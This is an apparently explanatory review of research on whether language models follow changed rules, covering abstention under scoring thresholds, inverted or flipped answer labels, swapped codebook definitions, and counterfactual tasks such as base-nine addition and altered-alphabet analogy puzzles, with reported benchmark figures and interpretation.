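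The larger effect of the instruction is also partly reasonable, because it alerts the model to a possibility that the scoring rule doesn't mention. The study does show that models, including stronger ones, still make these errors when given a clear instruction. With the explicit instruction and a penalty of 1, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10.2 per cent of the questions it had previously solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4 per cent. In a smaller test covering several subjects, GPT-5-mini did so on 42.2 per cent. Kim and Jung caution against comparing that figure directly with the mathematics result, because the two tests had different questions and numbers of options.

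### Checking the same question at several thresholds

A model's overall abstention rate can stay the same even as the model switches between answering and abstaining on individual questions. Moon's monotonicity test checks for switches that the rule doesn't allow.

Let pᵢ be a model's probability of being correct on question i. At threshold t, the rule tells the model to answer the questions in the set

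A(t) = {i : pᵢ > t}.

As the threshold rises, a model that follows the rule can stop answering some questions but can't start answering ones it declined before, because any probability above 0.9, for example, is also above 0.5. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 and answers it at 0.9 has broken the rule at least once.

The test requires only that a model's probabilities stay the same when the threshold changes, which Moon calls having threshold-independent beliefs. The probabilities don't have to be accurate, and the tester doesn't have to know them. Moon can't rule out that the stated threshold affects a model's estimate.

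Using prompts without the line naming the reply, Moon compared each checkpoint's decisions at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. The decisions broke the monotonic pattern on between 1.4 and 40.1 per cent of questions, depending on the checkpoint, with an average of 13.5 per cent. The three OLMo 3 checkpoints had by far the most violations, at 30 to 40 per cent.

The range is weaker evidence of differences between models than it seems. OLMo 2 had violations on only 1.4 to 2.5 per cent of questions, but it answered about 95 per cent of questions at every threshold. A model that always answers, or always abstains, has no violations even if it doesn't use the rule. The violation rate also depends on the number of thresholds. A model that decided whether to answer by coin toss would violate the pattern on 81 per cent of questions with five thresholds, but on 50 per cent with three.

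OLMo 3 wasn't applying a fixed cut-off, though some of its violations may come from decisions that were nearly even. In a separate check at temperature 1, Moon ran the same prompt five times on 100 questions, and the released OLMo 3 model made the same decision all five times on only 45 of them. The main experiment removed this randomness by always taking the most likely next word, but a small change in the prompt, such as a different number, can still tip a nearly even decision.

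With the line, violations over three thresholds fell to between 0.2 and 7.6 per cent. But the models were now abstaining on nearly everything, so this doesn't mean that the line made them follow the threshold. The released OLMo 3 model's decisions are consistent with estimates that put its chance of being correct below 0.5 on 483 of the 500 questions. When forced to answer those 483, it got 32 per cent right. A model that gave each of those answers a 32 per cent chance of being correct would decline them all at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, as the rule requires.

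It could therefore have been following the rule when it abstained on nearly every question, but with an estimate that can't separate good answers from bad ones. Better estimates would have justified answering more questions. Moon adjusted the checkpoints' judgements of their own answers to match how often those answers were correct, and on average the adjusted estimates were above 0.5 for 46 per cent of the questions.

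### Giving the model the probability

A model that doesn't respond to the threshold may be estimating its own accuracy poorly or failing to compare that estimate with the threshold. To test the comparison, Moon showed each checkpoint a question, the answer it had given earlier, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The stated probability ranged from 20 to 95 per cent.

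If the probability is 70 per cent, the model should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. At 40 per cent it should abstain under both thresholds, and at 95 per cent it should answer under both.

Let G(c, t) be the model's probability of choosing to give the answer when the stated probability is c and the threshold is t, and let D(c) = G(c, 0.5) − G(c, 0.9). Moon's measure of responsiveness is

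average of D(c) for c = 60, 70, 80 and 85 − average of D(c) for c = 20, 40 and 95.

The difference between the two averages is 1 − 0 = 1 for a model that follows the rule and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. Subtracting the second average prevents a model from scoring well just by becoming more cautious about everything. If a higher threshold made a model 20 percentage points less likely to answer at every stated probability, the two averages would be equal and the difference would be 0.

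The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037, which was reliably above zero but below the level Moon had set in advance as showing a failure to apply the threshold. A model can score low without ignoring the threshold completely, because responding gradually also lowers the score. For example, a model whose log-odds of answering rise by one unit for each unit increase in the log-odds of c would score only 0.22, even if it switched over at exactly the right places.

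Moon therefore also estimated the stated probability at which each checkpoint was equally likely to answer or abstain. For a model that follows the rule, this switching point equals the threshold.

| Released model | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

When the threshold rose by 0.4, OLMo 3's switching point rose by only 0.13. Tulu 3's fell instead, and its values are extrapolations because they lay below the lowest probability tested. OLMo 2 barely responded to the stated probability, so its switching points are meaningless.

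Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own judgement of whether the answer was correct as to the supplied probability, so their results don't isolate how well they compared that probability with the threshold. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the supplied probability, so its low score is better evidence that it made the comparison poorly.

Tulu 3 also did much better when Moon removed the question and answer and told it only that it had a candidate answer with a certain chance of being correct. Its three checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51 in this version, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 when they could see their own answers. The exact scores without a question are uncertain because that version used only one prompt for each combination of probability and threshold. Still, the difference suggests that Tulu 3 could make something like the required comparison but didn't when it could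 see its own answer.

Some of the other models responded even with the question present. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, although Moon tested them on only 20 questions. Yet when the models decided about their own answers, with the line naming the reply in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only 3.4 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 2.6 for Phi-4.

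Qwen3-14B's stated confidence doesn't explain its decisions about whether to answer. It claimed at least 90 per cent confidence in 87 per cent of its answers, so if it had compared that confidence with a threshold of 0.5 or 0.75, it would have declined at most 13 per cent of the questions. It declined about 65 per cent when the prompt stated the threshold. The model could at least roughly use a probability that someone gave it, but it seems to have decided whether to answer on some other basis.

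Larger models may be better at this comparison. In each of the three model families where Moon tested two sizes, the larger model responded more to the threshold when he supplied the probability. He tested no frontier models. Those in Kalai and colleagues' study generally abstained more as the threshold rose, so the nearly flat results for small models may not apply to frontier models.

### Which questions does a model decline?

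A model may abstain on a sensible share of questions but choose the wrong ones to decline. At a threshold of 0.75, the released OLMo 3 model declined 88 per cent of the 200 revised SimpleQA questions, but all 24 answers it gave were wrong. The released versions of the other three models declined between 11 and 24 per cent.

For a more systematic check, Moon asked each checkpoint whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "True". He then compared the questions the checkpoint had declined with an equal number that had the lowest probabilities. If the declined set contained more correct answers, declining the lowest-probability questions instead would have withheld fewer correct answers.

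On average, the declined questions contained 6.8 more correct answers per 100 abstentions. The difference ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more across checkpoints, and the average fell to 1.3 or rose to 14.8 depending on how Moon handled answers that changed between prompts. When he instead asked the models beforehand whether they knew the answer, the difference disappeared. The choice of grader also had a large effect. Moon treats the comparison as a warning about measurement rather than as evidence of how the models decide.

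Accuracy on the questions a model answers is easier to interpret than its abstention rate. With the line naming "I abstain", the 12 checkpoints answered only 7 to 9 per cent of questions, and got 82 per cent of those right at a threshold of 0.5, 84 per cent at 0.75 and 81 per cent at 0.9. They were selective, but no more so at higher thresholds. At 0.9, they would have scored slightly better on average by abstaining every time.

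A good score at one threshold can mislead in the same way as a high abstention rate. Without the line, OLMo 2 32B declined 36 per cent of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and got about 88 per cent of the rest right, well above what the rule required. But it declined 40 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 and 37 per cent at 0.9, so it hardly responded to the change in the rule. A test that used only the 0.75 threshold would have wrongly counted the model as following the rule.

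## Do models invert, relabel or redefine their answers when told to?

Unlike a stated threshold, an instruction to choose an incorrect option, or to label positive reviews "negative", doesn't require a model to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. A model that can find the ordinary answer only has to output something else. If it repeats the ordinary answer instead, we know the question wasn't too hard.

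### Inverting or doubling the answer

In July 2026, Farajidizaji and Raina tested five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on nine datasets. The models share a design and a training method, so differences between them mostly reflect size. Each model had to pick an incorrect option, reverse a sentiment or double the answer to a sum. The researchers turned off the models' "thinking" mode, so the results are for answers given without first writing out any reasoning.

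The table gives the IFFR in per cent, averaged over three wordings. A high figure means that the model kept giving the ordinary answer.

| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading comprehension) | 95.72 | 97.97 | 80.74 | 25.09 | 4.15 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 79.75 | 92.06 | 36.06 | 20.06 | 0.53 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 70.63 | 83.64 | 30.80 | 15.73 | 1.38 |
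| Multi-class Sentiment (social media) | 95.71 | 89.80 | 29.45 | 20.04 | 2.74 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 93.57 | 84.14 | 36.83 | 49.92 | 8.63 |
| FinancialPhraseBank (financial news) | 97.67 | 94.06 | 32.54 | 57.29 | 2.38 |
| MAWPS (arithmetic) | 60.83 | 24.21 | 25.23 | 4.19 | 5.61 |
| Calc-asdiv-a (arithmetic) | 60.14 | 24.18 | 29.73 | 6.31 | 1.41 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 60.69 | 21.51 | 19.91 | 5.19 | 17.73 |

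The smallest model mostly ignored the instruction. Its rates on multiple-choice questions and sentiment were 71 to 98 per cent, far too high to come from random answers, which would give 25 and 50 per cent respectively. The largest model's rates on these tasks were all below 9 per cent, too low for random answers. The 9-billion-parameter model is harder to judge because its rates on multiple-choice questions are fairly close to what random answers would give.

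IFFR rose from the smallest model to the next on all three multiple-choice datasets, so it didn't fall steadily with size. The smallest model may not have been better at following the new instructions, though. It got only 57 per cent of the OpenBookQA questions right under the ordinary instruction, compared with 73 per cent for the next model up. Some of its correct answers were probably guesses that any new wording could have changed, which would lower its IFFR.

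The 9-billion-parameter model also did worse than the 4-billion-parameter one on film reviews and financial news. On financial news, the spread between wordings is so wide that one of its three rates must be about 6 per cent or lower and another about 85 per cent or higher. This means one way of asking for the opposite sentiment worked almost every time and another usually failed. Of the three wordings, one asked the model to classify the text and return the opposite sentiment, and another told it to identify the correct label, not to output that label, and to output the incorrect one instead.

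Farajidizaji and Raina single out MultiArith as the main exception to the trend. Accuracy under the ordinary instruction rose from 78 per cent for the 9-billion-parameter model to 97 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter model, the two largest, but IFFR also rose, from 5.19 to 17.73 per cent. On average, the smaller model returned the undoubled answer to about 7 of the 141 problems it could solve, and the larger to about 31 of 175. The researchers conclude that the largest model sometimes reverts to ordinary arithmetic despite its high accuracy.

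The increase may be specific to this dataset, since IFFR fell on Calc-asdiv-a between the same two models. IFFR also varied with the wording, and its standard deviation across wordings was nearly 9 points for the largest model. Some of the 9-billion-parameter model's apparent successes could be arithmetic mistakes, which IFFR doesn't count as failures.

A model can follow an instruction to reverse a text's sentiment and still give the true sentiment, if it misclassifies the text and then reverses its mistake. When told to reverse the sentiment of social media posts, the largest model gave the true sentiment for 10 per cent of them, but it also misclassified about 10 per cent under the ordinary instruction. Its IFFR, which excludes those misclassified posts, was only 2.74 per cent.

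### Modifying the answer in other ways

Murthy and colleagues had already found that large models often fail when an instruction modifies the answer. Their tests, first published in October 2024, covered 19 models, from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o. The 13 kinds of instruction included reversing the correct answer, adding one to it, printing it in capitals, writing a number in words, and sorting only the incorrect options. Unlike the prompts in the Qwen3.5 study, theirs asked the models to reason before answering.

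The table shows models' accuracy when they only had to give the letter of the correct option, and their average accuracy over five groups of modifying instructions.

| Model | Letter only (%) | With a modifying instruction (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36 | 3 | 90.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55 | 24 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81 | 51 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 19 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79 | 38 | 52.5 |
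| Llama 3.1 405B | 83 | 49 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o | 81 | 52 | 36.2 |

Larger models lost less, as in the Qwen3.5 study, but even GPT-4o lost over a third of its accuracy. Some of this loss came from failed attempts to follow the instruction. The output had to match the required answer exactly, so a model that tried to print a long phrase backwards and misplaced one letter got no credit. Adding one to a number is much easier, yet GPT-4o's accuracy with that instruction was 32 percentage points lower than when it was asked for the letter alone.

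Asking for the text of the correct option instead of its letter lowered accuracy by about 20 per cent on average. Some models kept giving letters, while others wrote out their reasoning and never gave a final answer. GPT-4o lost only 4 points, so this failure mostly affected weaker models.

The control items, where the instruction doesn't apply, suggest that the extra instruction itself also causes errors. The strongest models lost 10 to 15 per cent of their accuracy on most of these items, and 35 per cent when the inapplicable instruction was to reverse the text or change its case. Holding on to a default answer can't explain these losses, because the correct answer hadn't changed. The extra instruction presumably lowered accuracy on the core items too.

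GPT-4o's losses don't contradict Qwen3.5 27B's low IFFRs, because those rates come from more lenient scoring. GPT-4o is also nearly two years older than the Qwen3.5 study. There appear to be no published results from such inversion tests for the 2026 frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it isn't clear whether the improvement with size has removed the problem in those models.

### Flipping the label names

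A related test keeps the classification the same and changes only the word the model must output for each category. The mapping from categories to words is called a verbalizer. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) used three kinds in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*. The table shows the words for film reviews.

| Kind of mapping | Output for a positive review | Output for a negative review |
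|---|---|---|
| Natural | "positive", "1" or "yes" | "negative", "0" or "no" |
| Neutral | "foo", "sfo" or "lake" | "bar", "lax" or "river" |
| Flipped | "negative", "0" or "no" | "positive", "1" or "yes" |

Each prompt states one pair of words. The researchers also swapped the neutral words, so that "bar" stood for a positive review. They used nine binary classification tasks, with 100 examples for each mapping.

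ChatGPT and GPT-4 did about as well with neutral words as with natural ones, so they could use an arbitrary label when the prompt defined it. With flipped words, their average accuracy fell by 11.8 and 15.7 percentage points. For the largest model in each of the four families tested, swapping 0 and 1 caused the least difficulty, swapping "yes" and "no" caused more, and swapping the category names caused the most. Reversing a word's meaning seems to be harder the closer the word is to the ordinary name of a category.

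Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, two families of early instruction-trained models, scored well below 50 per cent on the flipped mappings. With only two categories, this means they gave the ordinary label more often than the requested one. Larger models weren't always better. OPT-IML did worse at 30 billion parameters than at 1.3 billion.

When the category names were swapped, ChatGPT and GPT-4 followed the new mapping on some tasks and ignored it on others. Their accuracy averaged about 50 per cent across tasks, which Li and colleagues describe as close to random guessing. On film reviews, ChatGPT's accuracy rose by 1 point after the swap and GPT-4's fell by 5, so both followed the new mapping. On SICK, a test of whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, their accuracy fell by 96 and 99 points. A fall that large requires nearly every answer to go from right to wrong, so GPT-4 must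 have kept using "entailment" and "contradiction" in the usual way almost every time.

The researchers suggest that the inference tasks require more reasoning, which leaves a model less able to handle flipped labels. Asking the models to think step by step greatly improved their results on inference but had much less effect on sentiment, which supports this explanation. But difficulty can't fully explain the results. Two of the datasets ask whether a pair of sentences or questions mean the same thing. GPT-4 handled flipped labels on both, but ChatGPT did so on only one.

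A few worked examples helped GPT-4 much more than they helped ChatGPT. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, with the category names. These figures come from a later run with newer versions of both models.

| Model | Natural, no examples | Natural, four examples | Flipped, no examples | Flipped, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.8 | 85.1 | 52.1 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4 | 89.4 | 91.7 | 58.4 | 88.4 |

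GPT-4 could evidently apply a flipped mapping to nearly all these tasks, so its low score without examples reflects how it responded to the written instruction alone, not a lack of ability.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues, December 2025) applies the same kind of test to models that accept images as well as text. Developers often build such a model by attaching an image encoder to an existing language model and training the combination on questions about pictures. The researchers did this with Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then tested the resulting models on text-only classification tasks with natural, neutral and flipped labels. After training on a widely used set of 150,000 visual examples, both models scored lower than the original language models.

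Much of this decline may reflect longer replies rather than wrong labels. The score depends on how closely the words in the reply match the required label, so extra words lower it. "The movie review is positive" scores 0.4 when the required answer is "positive". Adding 5,000 training examples that specify an output format improved both models' scores. But on a second measure, which checks how much of the required label appears anywhere in the reply, the Llama 3.1 model improved only from 66.9 to 67.4 per cent, so it had mainly learned to leave out the extra words. The Llama 2 model improved from 49.9 to 59.8 per cent on this measure, so the training probably also affected its choice of label.

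### Exchanging the definitions

Flipping "positive" and "negative" is artificial, but researchers have ordinary reasons to give a familiar word an unusual meaning. Political scientists classify news reports using codebooks that define each category and explain borderline cases. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives the example of "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records demonstrations in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue in its definition, while another widely known scheme excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. A model that relies on the word "protest" instead of the codebook's definition would classify a supportive rally the same way under both codebooks and get one wrong.

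Halterman and Keith tested whether models use a category's definition or its name, using a 12-category codebook for political violence in Pakistan. In one test they replaced the names with uninformative ones such as "LABEL_1", and in another they swapped the names so that each had a different definition. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did worse in both tests.

In a simpler task, similar to a comprehension check, the researchers copied a definition word for word from the codebook and asked which label it belonged to. The two models usually answered correctly. They could find the definitions in a long prompt, but often didn't apply them to a news report.

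In a third test, the researchers added a rule that a category didn't apply to any document that discussed an elephant. They also added a sentence about supporting elephants to the document. The category should be ruled out only when both additions are present. A model had to answer correctly with both additions, with each one alone, and with neither, and both models did poorly. The label kept its usual meaning apart from this one exception, so confusion over swapped names can't explain the failures.

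Halterman and Keith also read samples of Mistral's answers. In one, the model suggested a pro-welfare label for a statement supporting more money for education, although the category's definition excludes education. In another, it chose "rally" for a report that contained that word but fitted the definition of a demonstration.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, moved each definition in a codebook to a different label and counted how many answers matched the new codebook, the original one or neither. If category j originally has the label ℓⱼ and the definition dⱼ, the new codebook attaches dⱼ to another label, ℓ_π(j), where π is a rearrangement that leaves no category in place. For a text that human coders put in category j, the answer ℓ_π(j) matches the new codebook and ℓⱼ matches the original. Any other answer matches neither.

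They ran ten rearrangements on 1,000 documents from each of three datasets. The table shows Mistral 7B's answers as percentages, next to the share that would match the new codebook if a model picked labels at random.

| Dataset | Labels | Follows new codebook | Random choice | Keeps original label | Another label | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 8 | 10.8 | 12.5 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 |
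| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9 | 8.3 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 |

Mistral followed the new codebook only about as often as a random choice would. The new definitions still changed many of its answers. If it had ignored them, its answers should have matched the original labels about as well as when the prompt contained only the label names. With only the names, it scored about 0.45 on the Pakistan data, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With the rearranged definitions, only 21 per cent of its answers kept the original label.

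The design may have contributed to this confusion. Moving a definition to another label leaves its text unchanged, and in the codebook that Halterman and Keith prepared for the Pakistan data, the definition of a riot begins with "A riot is". Other entries name the category that a borderline case belongs to. After the swap, the prompt would define a riot as a violent clash between groups but also tell the model to give such a clash a different label. A person could work out what the researchers wanted, but might reasonably hesitate. Removing these category names from the definitions, or replacing them with the new ones, would make the test fairer.

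Errors in the human labels also affect the counts. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a model's answer can differ from the reference label because the model failed to apply a clear rule, the codebook doesn't settle the case, or the reference label is doubtful. Halterman and Keith judged the human label to be wrong in 4 to 10 per cent of the answers they read from each dataset. Errors at that rate are enough to obscure small differences, but not to explain why so few answers followed the new definitions.

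Training on the original codebook made the models more accurate but less flexible. Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each dataset, then repeated the test. The share of answers that kept the original label rose in all six cases, by between 5 and 29 percentage points. The share that followed the new definitions changed by less than 4 points. One would expect this if each definition always comes with the same label in training, because the model can then learn to classify the texts without using the definitions.

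Labelled examples in the prompt had a larger effect. Many more answers followed the new codebook when the examples also used the rearranged labels. GPT-4 had responded similarly to four examples with flipped labels. Models may learn a new use of a word more easily from examples than from a definition.

Results are more favourable when the change is less extreme. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three models classify the same texts twice under competing definitions of six concepts. Scholars can defend more than one definition of terms like hate speech, fake news and terrorism. On average, exchanging the definitions always changed more answers than paraphrasing did. The models therefore responded to the meaning of a definition when it didn't contradict the label's name. But counting changed answers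 doesn't show how many changed in the way the new definition required.

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) reports two kinds of failure in nine models that classified toxic language in five datasets. When the prompt supplied a definition that matched the dataset, the models still made most of the errors they had made without one. They could also confidently follow a definition that didn't match the dataset, so their confidence in a label was a poor guide to whether the definition suited the data.

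## Does a model's skill survive a change in the rules of the task?

When a new rule changes the calculation itself, as a change of base does, a wrong answer can mean that the model ignored the rule or that it made a slip while applying it. The answer often contains a clue to which happened. In base nine, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8 and the left-hand digit of 27 or 46 counts nines instead of tens. To add 27 + 46, we start with 7 + 6, which is thirteen, or one nine and four, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 74. An answer of 73, the base-ten sum, would suggest that the model ignored the rule.

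| Output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 74 | correct |
| 73 | added in base ten throughout |
| 64 | worked in base nine but forgot the carried 1 |
| 67 | found the right total but wrote it in base ten |
| 81 | added in base ten, then converted the result to base nine |

Only an answer of 73 is consistent with a complete return to base ten. But 73 is also one away from the right answer, so a model could reach it by an ordinary slip. A tester would want to see the same pattern over many sums.

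### Eleven tasks with changed rules

In 2023, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 on eleven tasks, each under its usual rules and under changed ones. The tasks ranged from arithmetic and programming to finding chords on a retuned guitar. Accuracy usually fell when the rules changed, often steeply. The table shows three results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four, when prompted to think step by step. The last column is its score on the comprehension check, the easier question about the changed rule.

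| Task | Change | Usual rule (%) | Changed rule (%) | Check under changed rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | base nine | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting what a Python program prints | positions in a list start at 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |

Python normally counts positions from 0, so position 4 in "qrstu" is "u". If the rule changes so that counting starts at 1, position 4 is "t". GPT-4 usually got questions this short right, but a whole program may depend on several such steps. The model also can't just subtract one from every number in square brackets, because Python uses the same brackets to look up dictionary entries, which the new rule doesn't affect.

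These scores come only from core items. The researchers kept only sums and programs whose results differ between the two rules, and chess openings that are legal under only one of the two sets of rules. A model that applied the usual rules perfectly would therefore score zero under the changed ones.

If GPT-4 had ignored the swap and judged the chess openings as accurately as it did under the ordinary rules, it would have scored about 12 per cent. It actually scored 53.6 per cent, which is close to chance. Its answers may have been guesses, or may have followed the ordinary rules on some openings and the new ones on others, but they didn't follow the ordinary rules throughout. Its score was this low even though it correctly answered every check question about where the pieces now started.

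Half of the 200 questions in the base-nine check ask for the number after one ending in 0, which is the same in base ten. A model that kept counting in base ten would therefore score 50 per cent. Claude scored 47.5 per cent and PaLM-2 scored 53.5 per cent, so there is little sign that either model had understood the change of base. Their accuracy on the sums, which was below 1 per cent, therefore doesn't show whether they could have added in base nine.

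GPT-4's 90 per cent is much better, but if all its errors were on the half of the questions that require carrying, it got only 80 per cent of those right. Even if it made errors independently in a fifth of columns, it would still get about 64 per cent of two-digit sums right, since each has two columns. It got 38.6 per cent, so mistakes about when to carry don't seem to account for the whole drop.

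GPT-4's accuracy at base-nine addition fell from 38.6 per cent with two digits to 32.2 with three and 14.6 with four, while its base-ten accuracy was still 83.4 per cent with four digits. If it had ignored the base in a fixed share of sums and calculated well in the rest, its base-nine accuracy would have fallen only a little. Many of the errors on long sums were therefore probably slips, or returns to base ten partway through. Wu and colleagues read the same figures as a sign of memorisation, since a model that has memorised base-ten results would lose less accuracy in base ten as the sums get longer. The two readings are compatible, and the accuracy figures alone don't show how many of the wrong answers would have been right in base ten.

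GPT-4 got 48.1 per cent of two-digit base-nine sums right with one worked example in the prompt, and 88.4 per cent with 16. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that the gains were levelling off. But the gap had shrunk from about 60 percentage points to under 12, so GPT-4 could do most of these sums. The examples spelled out each step, including the carrying, so they may have helped by teaching a method as well as by making the rule harder to overlook.

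### Is the new task harder, or only rarer?

Wu and colleagues tried to choose changes that kept a task about as difficult, but they admit that this isn't always possible. Sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average, and base eleven needs an extra digit to stand for ten. The choice of items also adds a little difficulty, because a sum can only come out differently in base nine if it involves a carry, whereas about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base ten involve none.

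Some musical tasks are harder to compare across rules. One asks for a particular note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the familiar key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues reply that relying on this extra step may itself be a sign of skill tied to the familiar key. That is reasonable, but it means a lower score can reflect both extra difficulty and dependence on the usual rule.

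Comparing several changed rules with each other is the best way to separate difficulty from familiarity. GPT-4 scored 74.0 per cent in base sixteen and 56.5 in base eleven, even though base sixteen ought to be harder because it adds six new digits instead of one. It also scored 60.2 in base eight and only 38.6 in base nine. Programmers use bases eight and sixteen, so both appear in far more text than the other two.

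Another task allows an even closer comparison, because two of its rule changes are equally complicated. The model has to give coordinates for objects on different sides of a room, and the prompt defines which way each compass direction points. GPT-4 placed all the objects correctly in 71 per cent of rooms when north and south were swapped, but in only 23 per cent when east and west were swapped, though on the check it stated the new directions correctly every time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the north-south swap is more familiar because the vertical axis points up in some graphics programs and down in others. But Claude did better with east and west swapped (71 per cent) than with north and south swapped (50 per cent), so familiarity doesn't explain every model's results.

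McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) make frequency the main explanation in *Embers of Autoregression*. "Autoregression" means predicting the next word of a text, which is how language models get most of their training. They predict that a model will do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity, even when the task has a single correct answer that doesn't depend on probability.

Simple ciphers illustrate this. To decode one, you move each letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet, and moving 12 places is no harder in principle than moving 13. But a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text, because people have long used it to hide jokes and spoilers. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 perfectly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it returned "Wait, we are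 not prepared for the apocalypse yet." When GPT-4 translated sentences into Pig Latin, a children's word game, it scored 42 per cent with the most common version of the rules and 23 per cent with a rare one.

On this account, accuracy declines as versions of a task become rarer, and the usual rule is the most common version. A model can then fail under a rare rule without going back to the common one. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and it correctly answered 622.4. When they changed the formula to 7/5 and 31, GPT-4 answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. It was less accurate with the unfamiliar formula, but it had not used the temperature formula, which would have given 622.4 again.

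A model's accuracy can depend on how common the answer text is, even when the rule stays the same. GPT-4 reversed a sequence of words correctly 97 per cent of the time when the result was a likely sentence, and 53 per cent when it was an unlikely one. This complicates rule-change tests, because a new rule may require less likely text as well as a different calculation. A tester could reduce the problem by choosing items whose answers are about equally common under both rules, as 73 and 74 probably are.

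McCoy and colleagues set aside the later training that teaches models to follow instructions, because it is much shorter than training on next-word prediction. Their account explains why rare rules are difficult, but it can't predict how much later training would reduce the difficulty.

### Letter puzzles with an altered alphabet

Wu and colleagues supposed that people would cope with unfamiliar rules given enough time, but they didn't test any people. Researchers who study analogies have compared people and models on unfamiliar rules, and they disagree about what the results mean.

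In a letter-string puzzle, a solver sees "abcd" change to "abce" and has to change "ijkl" in the same way. Most people answer "ijkm". In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most types of these puzzles, and concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested this claim by putting in the prompt a made-up alphabet that began x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n, j. Suppose "xylk" changes to "xylw" and the solver has to change "bfzt" in the same way. In the new alphabet w comes after k and n comes after t, so the answer is "bfzn". A solver who went back to the ordinary alphabet would answer "bfzu". Their puzzles also skipped a letter, which would make the answer in this example "bfzj". GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on these puzzles than on ordinary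 ones.

The fullest comparison with people is by Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave the puzzles to 263 people and three models: GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' prompts always included the alphabet, even the ordinary one, so they all had the same layout.

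On the simplest puzzles, people remained accurate with the altered alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. Some of the more complex puzzles also reversed the order of the letters or inserted distracting ones. People and models both did badly on the hardest of these, whichever alphabet they used, so the difference was smaller. The models generally did well on a comprehension check in which they had to say which letter came before or after another in the altered alphabet.

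The human results partly answer the objection about difficulty, because they show that an altered alphabet doesn't make a simple puzzle much harder for people. It could still make the puzzle much harder for a language model. Webb, Holyoak and Lu make this argument in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (April 2024), a reply to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argue that a model has to convert each letter to its position in the new alphabet, which requires precise counting, and that language models are known to count badly. If so, the failures wouldn't be failures of analogy.

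To test this, Webb and colleagues gave Hodel and West's puzzles, and similar ones that didn't skip letters, to nearly 200 people and to GPT-4 with and without the ability to write and run code. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people, but with code its accuracy didn't differ significantly from theirs (p = 0.496). Although the prompt never suggested using code, GPT-4 often wrote some to look up the positions of letters in the made-up alphabet, so it was clearly working with the changed alphabet.

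The experiment is weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle, because access to code wasn't the only difference between the two versions. The researchers told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length first. They also tested the version with code on 120 puzzles instead of 600, and when it declined to answer, they reran it until it answered. To separate counting from reasoning, they would have needed a version that could reason at length but couldn't run code.

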